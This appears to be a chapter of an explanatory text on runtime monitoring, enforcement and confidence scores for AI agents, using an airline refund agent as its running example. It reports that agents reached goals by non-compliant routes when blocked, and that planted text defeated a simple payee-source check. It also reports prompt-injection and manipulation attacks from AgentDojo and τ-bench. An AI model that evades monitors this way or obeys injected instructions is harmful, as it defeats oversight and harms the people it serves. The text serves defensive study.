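*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defends this focus on possible continuations by arguing that a monitor usually observes only the beginning of a longer trace. But the airline has some complete traces. Once it permanently closes a passenger's case, no continuation is possible, so it can determine whether the agent ever replied.

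### Rules that no finite trace can settle

A single payment to a blocked account refutes the rule "the agent never pays a blocked account", but no amount of good behaviour can confirm it. One reply confirms the rule "the agent eventually replies to this passenger", but a month of silence doesn't refute it, because the agent could still reply.

A monitor for the rule "every complaint eventually receives a reply" would always report "undecided", because no finite trace can show that the rule has been satisfied or violated. An unanswered complaint might still get a reply, and an agent that has answered every complaint so far might ignore the next one.

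Bauer and colleagues use a definition of monitorability from Pnueli and Zaks (2006), in which a rule is monitorable after a given trace if some further sequence of events would produce a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues call the rule itself monitorable if this holds after every finite trace. Of the 97 formulas they collected, 43 (44 by another count in the same paper) had monitors that could only ever report "undecided". Engineers had written these rules for real systems, so the problem also occurs in practice.

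Even a monitorable rule can have violations that the monitor never detects. One example is the rule "the agent never pays a blocked account and eventually closes the case". It is monitorable because, at any point, a payment to a blocked account would violate it. But if the agent pays no blocked account and leaves the case open for ever, it breaks the rule without producing any finite trace that proves the violation. Stricter definitions of monitorability exclude this rule.

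In practice, a rule that requires a future event is usually given a deadline so that a monitor can detect violations. If every complaint must receive a reply within 14 days, the monitor can report a violation on day 15. MonPoly accepts rules about future events only if they have a time limit.

A deadline doesn't help a monitor check equal treatment. Suppose the airline requires that two passengers with identical claims get the same refund, whatever their names. One passenger's trace can't show a violation, because the rule also concerns how the agent treats the other passenger. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several traces a *hyperproperty*. The airline could search its logs for pairs of similar claims, but real claims rarely differ only in the name. An invariance test on the passenger's name before release checks the rule more directly.

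### Measuring how close a system came

For physical systems, the margin by which a machine obeys or breaks a rule often matters. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for rules about measurements that change over time, such as speed or distance. It can give a verdict and also a number for that margin, called *robustness*, which is positive if the measurements obey the rule and negative if they break it.

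Suppose a rule requires an airport's self-driving baggage tractor to have stayed at least 2 metres from people in all of the last four readings, and those readings were 5.0, 3.1, 2.4 and 2.9 metres. Subtracting 2 from each gives margins of 3.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.4 metres, because the rule must hold at every reading. If the next reading is 1.7 metres, the robustness falls to −0.3 metres.

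The monitor takes the smallest value for "historically" and "and". It takes the largest for "once" and "or", because one good moment or one true part is enough to satisfy them. "Not" reverses the sign. If a rule combines distance with speed, engineers need to put both on a common scale first, because the smaller of 0.4 metres and 0.2 metres per second means little otherwise.

The number also shows how far off the readings can be without making the verdict wrong. With a robustness of 0.4 metres, the tractor obeyed the rule if every reading was within 0.3 metres of the true distance. If the readings could be wrong by 0.5 metres, the tractor may have come too close.

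### When the facts may be wrong

A neural network may estimate the tractor's distance from people using a camera image, and its errors can be large. If it fails to recognise a crouching worker, it may report the distance to someone else 10 metres away, and a margin of 0.4 metres doesn't protect against that error.

Temporal rules can also make small error rates matter more. Suppose the network misjudges 1 reading in 1,000, and the tractor takes ten readings a second. A rule about the last minute depends on 600 readings. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one reading is wrong is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. But real errors tend to cluster, because a person who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. Engineers could ignore isolated readings to reduce false alarms, but this would delay the response to a real person and wouldn't help with clustered errors.

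The refund agent has a similar problem with text. If staff approve refunds by email, another language model may have to decide whether each reply is an approval. Suppose a staff member replies, "Fine by me once she's sent the receipt." If the model records approve(A), the monitor will allow the refund even though the passenger hasn't sent the receipt.

Facts can also be missing or late. If staff approve order B at 10:58 but the message arrives at 11:03, the monitor will wrongly report a violation at 11:00. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) note that runtime verification usually assumes that the monitor can observe everything it needs. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a method for monitoring with delayed or lost messages.

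*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for facts the monitor can't observe clearly. One means the rule is undefined and will stay that way. Another means the outcome is unknown, but the monitor will never observe a violation. These verdicts are more informative than "undecided", which could mean that the important event hasn't happened yet or that the monitor couldn't observe it. They don't help when the monitor receives clear but false information.

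### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can write an exact formula for "the model has misread this email". *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes monitoring surrogates, which are measurable signals that tend to change when a network becomes less reliable. One such signal is how unfamiliar an input is.

A common kind of detector uses the network's internal description of each input, which is a long list of numbers. Engineers store these lists for a large set of ordinary inputs. When a new input arrives, the detector measures how far the input's list is from the nearest stored lists and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. If the airline sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary requests exceed it, staff will get about 100 flags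 on a normal day.

The daily total may be more useful than any single flag. If it jumps from 100 to 1,500 after the January storm, the airline has good reason to doubt its June measurements, even if the agent handled most of the flagged requests correctly.

Such warnings are needed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite research in which networks that look for polyps (growths in the bowel) detected significantly fewer when the medical centre or the lighting changed. They also cite a skin-cancer system that failed on skin tones rare in its training data. There is weaker evidence that detectors would catch these failures in service. They review existing detectors and sketch a system for diagnosing heart disease, but they don't measure how many of its errors the monitors would catch. They warn that researchers don't yet fully understand where such methods work, and that others have disputed the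 accuracy reported for many detectors of adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to mislead the network.

Engineers can test a detector on artificially altered data, which is easier than testing the network on every plausible input. For example, they can blur images and count how many the detector misses. This measures the miss rate for blurred images, but a new camera or a different group of patients may change the data in ways nobody thought to imitate.

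Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many wrong answers. The airline's tests included plenty of half-used tickets, so the Lisbon passenger's request would look familiar even though the agent would get it wrong. The detector might also flag a request in Icelandic for which the agent gives the right refund.

### What a sound monitor still proves

A monitor is *sound* if every verdict it gives follows from the rule and the recorded trace. Monitors are programs, so bugs can make them unsound. Schneider, Basin and colleagues (2019), in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, wrote a monitor and proved its algorithm correct using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They then compared its results with those of two unverified tools, MonPoly and DejaVu, on randomly generated inputs. Both tools deviated from the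 standard meaning of the logic in some unusual cases.

On one fairly complex formula, the verified monitor processed about 4,000 events a second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. That is still far more than the airline needs, since its 10,000 daily requests would average between two and three events a second even if each produced 20. The proof doesn't cover reading the formulas and logs, for which the monitor relies on MonPoly's unverified code.

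With a sound monitor, the airline can claim that every refund the monitor allowed had a recorded approval of the same order in the previous 24 hours. Like the proof about the $500 limit, this holds whatever the model does, but it also depends on accurate clocks and a complete trace that nobody has tampered with. The claim applies to each refund separately. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit in research on language-model agents, where monitoring guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

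The claim is also only about recorded approvals. Suppose the agent requests 200 refunds a day that staff did not approve in their replies, and the model that reads the replies mistakes 3% of them for approvals. Six unapproved refunds a day then get through, even though the monitor works correctly. To bound that number, the airline has to measure how often the model misreads replies. If it finds no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen replies that weren't approvals, the 3/n bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000, or at most one unapproved refund every five days on average. This bound is statistical, whereas the claim about recorded approvals is proved.

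Having staff approve refunds with a button in the booking system could avoid most of this uncertainty. The monitor would then receive the approval directly, without a model having to interpret an email.

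## Does blocking forbidden actions make the whole task safe?

A monitor that detects an unapproved refund protects the airline only if other software acts on the verdict before the refund goes out. This step, called enforcement, can mean blocking the action, replacing it, handing the case to a fallback or stopping the agent.

Blocking one payment is simple enough, but the passenger still has a half-used ticket and wants an answer. The agent will continue the conversation, and whether the case ends well depends on what it does next.

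### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it just before a forbidden one. The monitor has no information about what the program would do later, and it can't compare one run with another. Schneider showed that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violations always happen at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. An example is "Never pay a refund without approval." The monitor can't enforce "Every complaint eventually gets a reply", which isn't a safety property, because halting the agent at any moment would only prevent a reply.

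Schneider assumed that the monitor could prevent any step it observed. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by a group that includes MonPoly's developers, separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The rule "reply within 14 days" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop the deadline from passing.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005) studied monitors, which they called edit automata, that can also suppress or insert actions. Suppose the airline requires that cancelling a ticket and refunding it either both happen or both don't. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this without blocking every cancellation, because once it lets a cancellation through, the refund may never follow. An edit automaton can hold the cancellation until the agent requests the refund, then release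 both. If the agent never requests the refund, the ticket stays valid.

This works only if the agent can continue while the monitor holds its action. When an agent cancels a ticket, it normally receives a confirmation number. If none arrives, the agent may get stuck. If the monitor supplies a false one, the agent may tell the passenger that the ticket is cancelled when it isn't.

### Switching to a simpler controller

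A moving machine often can't just skip a bad action, so something else has to take control. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but the switch hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state where the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

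Take the airport's baggage tractor, which must stay at least 2 metres from people. A neural network steers it, and the simple controller only applies the brakes. Suppose the tractor travels at 5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate:

5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the tractor covers another metre. The switch checks the distance ten times a second, so the tractor may travel another half metre between checks. Adding the required 2 metres brings the total to 8.5 metres. If a worker might walk towards the tractor at 1.5 metres per second for the 2.3 seconds it takes to stop, the switch has to act when the worker is about 12 metres away.

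A monitor that waited until the machine broke the 2-metre rule would therefore act far too late. Engineers call the set of states from which the simple controller can still succeed the *recovery region*, and the switch has to act before the machine leaves it. They have to prove that braking works from everywhere in that region and that the switch always acts in time, but they don't have to prove anything about the neural network that steers. The switch would still fail if the distance reading were wrong.

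### Removing unsafe choices in advance

*Shielding* restricts a system's choice of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes one shield that gives a learning system a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that replaces any unsafe action the system chooses.

Suppose the tractor must never enter a taxiway. A steep ramp leads down to it, and a loaded tractor can't stop on the ramp. No rule mentions the ramp, but a tractor that drives onto it will end up on the taxiway. A program can work this out as follows:

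1. Mark every forbidden state, here the taxiway.
2. Mark any state where every available action could lead to a marked state. This adds the ramp.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, remove any action that could lead to a marked state.

At the junction above the ramp, the shield removes "go down" and leaves "stay" and "turn back". Every unmarked state has at least one action left, so a tractor that starts in an unmarked state always has a safe option.

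The calculation needs a model of every relevant state and of everything that could happen after each action. Engineers can build one for a tractor on a fixed route, but not for every conversation a passenger might have with the refund agent. They could still model a small part of the refund process, such as the order in which the agent looks up, cancels and refunds a ticket.

### What is a safe state for an agent that pays refunds?

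Halting, switching and shielding all require a safe state that the system can still reach. For the tractor, this usually means standing still. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller has to be able to keep it flying.

For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is to pay nothing, change nothing and hand the case to staff. This works if the agent has only looked things up so far. Once it has sent a bank transfer, the airline can ask for the money back but may not get it. The airline also can't take back a message that the passenger has already read and acted on, as Moffatt did.

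Blocking a forbidden action can leave a task half-finished, which can be worse than never starting it. Suppose an agent cancels a passenger's return flight and the monitor, correctly applying its rule, then blocks the refund. The passenger now has neither the seat nor the money.

The airline therefore has to design safe states into the process. It can put irreversible steps last, hold each payment for an hour, and have the agent draft important messages for staff to send. It also needs enough staff to take over. If the monitor diverts 500 cases a day and staff can handle 300, the queue grows by 200 a day. A passenger stranded by the January storm may need a hotel that night, so waiting in that queue is itself harmful.

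### Attaching rules to an agent's actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for enforcing rules on language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the task, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and let it choose again. This last response is the least predictable, because the model that proposed the violation also chooses the next step.

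Wang and his co-authors gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs in the role of the user and allowed 58 they judged harmless. Of the 89 programs the rules didn't flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the fault in question. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%.

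They also tested a household robot agent, which carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation.

These results are good, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they were testing. The tests therefore show that the software can enforce a suitable rule once somebody has thought of it, but they provide much less evidence about hazards nobody anticipated. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household agent, its rules missed about 29% of the hazards.

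### Generating a permitted action instead

When an agent's action is blocked, the agent still needs a useful alternative. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the model is generating it and makes the model produce another if the call would break a rule.

One rule in the Agent-C tests requires an agent to look up a customer successfully before opening an order, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C converts the rule, the trace so far and the proposed call into a logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, to check whether any continuation of the trace could still obey the rule. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call.

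With an open model, Agent-C can access the probabilities of the model's possible next words, so it can delete part of a call and generate that part again. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C gives it an error message and doesn't carry out any call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeyed the rules before a call that Agent-C returns, it still obeys them afterwards. The proof assumes that no other process changes the relevant records between the check and the call, so it doesn't apply if, for example, a staff member reassigns an order in that time. Agent-C also can't force the agent to do something later. If a rule requires a follow-up action and the agent ends the conversation without taking it, Agent-C can only report an error.

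They tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with another language model playing the customer. Their main measure of usefulness, which they call "utility", was the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that the agent completed correctly without breaking any safety rule.

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had followed them in 23.5% of retail tasks without any enforcement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed them in 93.0% of retail tasks and 70.0% of airline tasks. The 100% result mostly confirms the proof, because the researchers tested the same policies that Agent-C enforced.

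Agents also completed more tasks. On retail tasks, the safe success rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 11.3% to 42.1%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 76.5% to 80.5%. This is probably because the models often had a permitted action available but didn't choose it first. If an agent tries to skip the customer lookup, Agent-C rejects the call, and the agent can then do the lookup and finish the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped fewer steps, so it had less to gain.

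Agent-C also helped when the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the intended harm in 29% of the 17 retail tasks of this kind without Agent-C, and in none of them with it.

An agent can follow every rule and still fail the task. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no rules on the ordinary airline tasks but completed only 43.5% of them. τ-bench compares the final booking records with the correct ones, so an agent fails if it changes the wrong flight, even if no rule prohibits the change.

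Kamath and colleagues also wrote AgentSpec rules for the same tasks. Agents using these rules followed the policies in 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks, well below the results that AgentSpec's own developers reported for other tasks. Kamath and colleagues developed a competing system, Agent-C, and may not have used AgentSpec as well as its creators would. In one case, Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, AgentSpec had a slightly higher safe success rate than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

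### Warning before the violation

Agent-C acts when the model proposes a forbidden call, which is early enough to stop a payment but may be too late for a physical hazard. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect danger sooner by estimating the probability that the system will stay safe. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot breaks no rule when it leaves to fetch a parcel, but the risk starts to rise.

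ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs. In one set of records, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on at the next step. ProbGuard therefore estimates the probability of that change as 31/184, or about 17%. Together, these estimates form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the current one.

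Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that when the robot is away and the stove is on, the next step ends safely with probability 0.7, leaves the situation unchanged with probability 0.2 and breaks the rule with probability 0.1. If x is the probability of eventually breaking the rule, then:

x = 0.1 + 0.2x

This gives x = 0.125, so the robot has an 87.5% chance of staying safe. If the robot is still in the kitchen with the stove on, and is equally likely to finish safely or leave, its chance of eventually breaking the rule is half of 0.125, so it has about a 94% chance of staying safe. A monitor that intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below 90% therefore lets the robot cook but calls it back as soon as it leaves.

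In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting that gave no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter settings. These are the longest warnings, so they don't show how much time a driver would usually have.

In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% when it prompted the agent to reconsider, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. When ProbGuard stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell by 93.60%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

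Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also analyse how many recorded runs ProbGuard needs for its model to be close to the real probabilities, but that analysis no longer applies if behaviour changes after the recordings. The yes-or-no facts must include whatever makes a situation dangerous. If they leave out how long the stove has been on, the monitor will treat one minute and nine minutes the same.

### Replaying recorded attacks

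An early warning also needs a trace that contains the right information. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found that existing security tests often leave this information out. They applied temporal rules to recorded runs from three of these tests, without running any agent. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails or other material can divert an agent from its task. STAC contains sequences of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause harm together. R-Judge contains records of agent behaviour labelled safe or unsafe.

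The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. In the AgentDojo runs, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In STAC, they flagged the final harmful action in 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%).

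If the airline had the same false alarm rate, it would flag about 2,900 good requests a day. Kekatos and colleagues say that such rules may help people decide which cases to review but aren't precise enough to block actions automatically.

The false alarms came mainly from missing data. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so any rule that requires approval flags every action it covers. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work involves paying people, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The airline's monitor wouldn't have this problem, because the booking system records approvals.

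Timing was also a weakness. The rules flagged 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks before the final harmful call and 17.7% only at that call, and they missed the rest. Early warnings typically came just one tool call before the harm. Because the test was a replay, it can't show what the agents would have done if the software had blocked them.

More specific rules, such as checking whether a payee's details came from a legitimate source, were better at separating attacks from ordinary work. But an attacker can sometimes plant text that makes a false source look legitimate. In the replay, this defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each detail to the specific lookup that produced it. The revised check caught at least as many attacks and flagged no more harmless runs.

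### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how software that blocks an agent's actions mid-task affects the task as a whole. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the same 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench.

The researchers compared three designs. In the basic design, the model calls tools directly. In the checked design, the same model also plans each step and reviews each action before it happens. The policy-checked design is the same, except that the reviewer also receives the company's written rules. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

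The reviewer in this study is a language model, so it can miss violations and reject good actions. It isn't a sound monitor like those in the previous section. When it rejects an action, it explains why, and the agent can try again, up to a total of three attempts. If the reviewer rejects the third attempt, the software carries it out anyway so that the conversation can continue. This happened in only 28 runs, and when the researchers counted those runs as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

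On retail tasks, the reviewer stopped up to 94.1% of the non-compliant actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. Even so, the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and type of task, and 5.3% in the other. For example, with policy checking, GPT-OSS-20B reached the correct final result in 23.3% of airline runs but broke at least one rule in every one of them.

Both results can be true because a single violation is enough to make a task unsafe. Suppose an agent proposes ten non-compliant actions in a task, and the reviewer has an independent 94.1% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.941¹⁰, or about 54%. The 94.1% is also a share of proposals, so an agent that makes the same forbidden proposal three times can add three interceptions to the count without getting closer to a safe result.

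The agents mostly reached their goals by other non-compliant routes. They did this in the basic design too, so it wasn't just a reaction to blocking. The basic design's safe success rate was only 0% to 2.6%, so blocking didn't cause the low rates, but the reviewer didn't raise them much.

According to Sah and colleagues, the agent failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. Allowing more turns made little difference in a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Overall success rose from 3.2% to 5.2% when the limit increased from 15 to 30 turns, but didn't improve further with limits of up to 80. The safe success rate stayed near zero.

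The "tax" in the title is the extra computing. The two checked designs needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model as the basic one and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The airline might accept this to prevent harmful refunds, but in this study it would have completed very few more tasks safely.

### Why did Agent-C do so much better?

Agent-C and the verifier-tax study used the same benchmark but got very different results. The table shows each study's safe success rates without enforcement and with the strictest enforcement it tested, which for Sah and colleagues is the policy-checked design.

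| Study | Model | Tasks | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | Retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Airline | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Retail | 11.3% | 42.1% |
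| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5 | Retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |

The poor results in the verifier-tax study may be due more to the type of enforcement than to weak models. Sah and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of the models they used and still improved greatly with Agent-C. Agent-C checks exact rules against the company's records, while the reviewer in the verifier-tax study is a language model that reads text and makes a judgement.

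Other differences between the studies make it hard to be sure. Sah and colleagues used a small language model to play the customer, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies also counted violations differently. Their results differ widely even without enforcement, so at least part of the gap is unrelated to how well each system blocks actions. Running both systems with the same models, simulated customers and scoring would help settle the question.

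Both studies also cover only two kinds of customer service and use simulated customers. Dantas and colleagues report that nobody has independently replicated the verifier-tax figures, but they found two other benchmarks with a similar gap between avoiding unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. In one, the best agent both completed the task and followed every safety constraint in fewer than 40% of tasks. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably, which suggests the problem depends partly on design.

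### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. They graded the evidence for nine main claims as high, moderate, low or very low using GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim started at high and dropped one level for each of these problems found in its evidence: weak study methods, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data.

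Seven of the nine claims received the lowest grade, so further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They include the 100% compliance reported for Agent-C and AgentSpec, ProbGuard's 15.84-second warning and the verifier tax. The other two received a moderate grade. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The other is that language models usually produce grammatically correct formulas when they translate requirements into temporal logic, though the formulas may still express the wrong requirement.

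Even these grades may be too high, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low". Dantas and colleagues say that readers who prefer this stricter standard should lower every grade by one level. When the team repeated its search in September 2026, it also found ten studies that met the review's criteria and had been available during the original search, but had been missed.

The review's verifier-tax claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), also overstates the findings of the underlying study. With policy checking, the rate rose slightly in three of the four combinations of model and task type and stayed at zero in the fourth.

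## Where do confidence scores come from, and do they match how often the system is right?

If an agent changes the wrong booking without breaking a rule, a monitor won't flag it, but a low confidence score might. The Lisbon refund went to staff because its score of 0.7 was below the airline's limit of 0.9. How many bad refunds that limit catches depends on where the scores come from.

### Four sources of a score

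A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. If the agent has to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Does this passenger qualify?", the probability of "yes" can serve as the score. The model has already calculated this probability, so using it takes almost no extra computation. But, as with Agent-C, the airline needs access to these probabilities, which a closed model may not provide.

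Longer answers are harder to score this way. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36, even if the model was only choosing between two ways of wording the same decision. Averaging over the tokens reduces the effect of length, but the score still mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. Engineers can instead show the model its own answer in a second, short query, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score.

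The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one after its answer, such as "Confidence: 80%". This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model produces that number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may have little to do with how often such answers are right.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. If seven out of ten agree, the score is 0.7. The airline needs no special access, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

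Engineers can also train a small classifier on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They record the activations for perhaps a few thousand answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Once trained, the classifier adds very little computation to each new answer. The airline would need labelled cases that resemble its real requests and access to the model's internals, which sellers of closed models don't normally give.

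### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions. It scores 600 of them at 0.95, and 510 of those (85%) are right. It scores the other 400 at 0.7, and 280 of those (70%) are right. The first group has a gap of 0.10 between score and accuracy, and the second has no gap. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives:

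0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06

This is the *expected calibration error*, or calibration error for short. Real scores take many values, so researchers first sort them into ranges. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of ranges can change which method ranks best.

To decide which cases staff should review, the airline also needs wrong decisions to score lower than right ones. The usual measure is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. The 1,000 decisions above give about 0.61, only a little better than random scores.

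A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for review. For example, the agent could match June's rate of 1 harmful refund in 500 by giving every decision a 99.8% chance of being harmless, but that wouldn't help staff find the harmful ones.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of score on 11 language models. The table shows average results for four of the scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

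| Source of the score | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation from the model's attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Classifier on activations at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The score based on attention patterns (which describe how strongly each token influences later ones) was close to the real accuracy on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The adjusted token probabilities separated them well, but a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of being right. An airline could use these probabilities to pick the 200 riskiest refunds of the day, but not to estimate how many of those were wrong.

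### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a score ranks answers well but is too high or too low, engineers can often correct it using labelled cases. The best-known method is *temperature scaling*, which Chuan Guo and colleagues tested on image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A classifier gives each possible label a raw score *z*, then turns the raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T first:

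probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all labels j)

Suppose a classifier gives "refund" a raw score of 3 and "no refund" a raw score of 0. Temperature scaling divides both scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 1, the probability of "refund" is 95%. With T = 2, it is 82%. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases kept out of training. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes the same decisions with more realistic probabilities. For one image classifier, Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the calibration error from about 0.165 to 0.013.

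The method is still a useful first step because it takes little work. But a T chosen in June may be wrong for the requests that arrive after the January storm, and no value of T can help much if right and wrong answers have nearly the same scores. The method also assumes a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can express one decision in thousands of ways.

### Counting meanings instead of words

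*Semantic entropy* treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as the same answer because they have the same meaning. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and used another language model to group them by meaning. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The researchers then measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups.

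Suppose the airline asks its agent ten times what it owes a passenger stranded by the storm. Seven answers amount to "a hotel and meals", two to "meals only" and one to "nothing". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic entropy multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the *nat* because the calculation uses natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. Semantic entropy also distinguishes cases that have the same agreement score. With seven answers in one group, the agreement score is always 0.7, but the entropy is 0.61 if the other three agree with one another and 0.94 if they all differ.

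Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping the answers by meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were from 2023 or earlier and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), so the results don't show how well the method works on today's largest models.

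Neither semantic entropy nor simple agreement can detect an error that the model makes every time. If the agent always overlooks the flown leg to Lisbon, all ten answers will be "refund $640", and the entropy will be 0, the same as for a simple request that it always gets right. Farquhar and colleagues intended semantic entropy only for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

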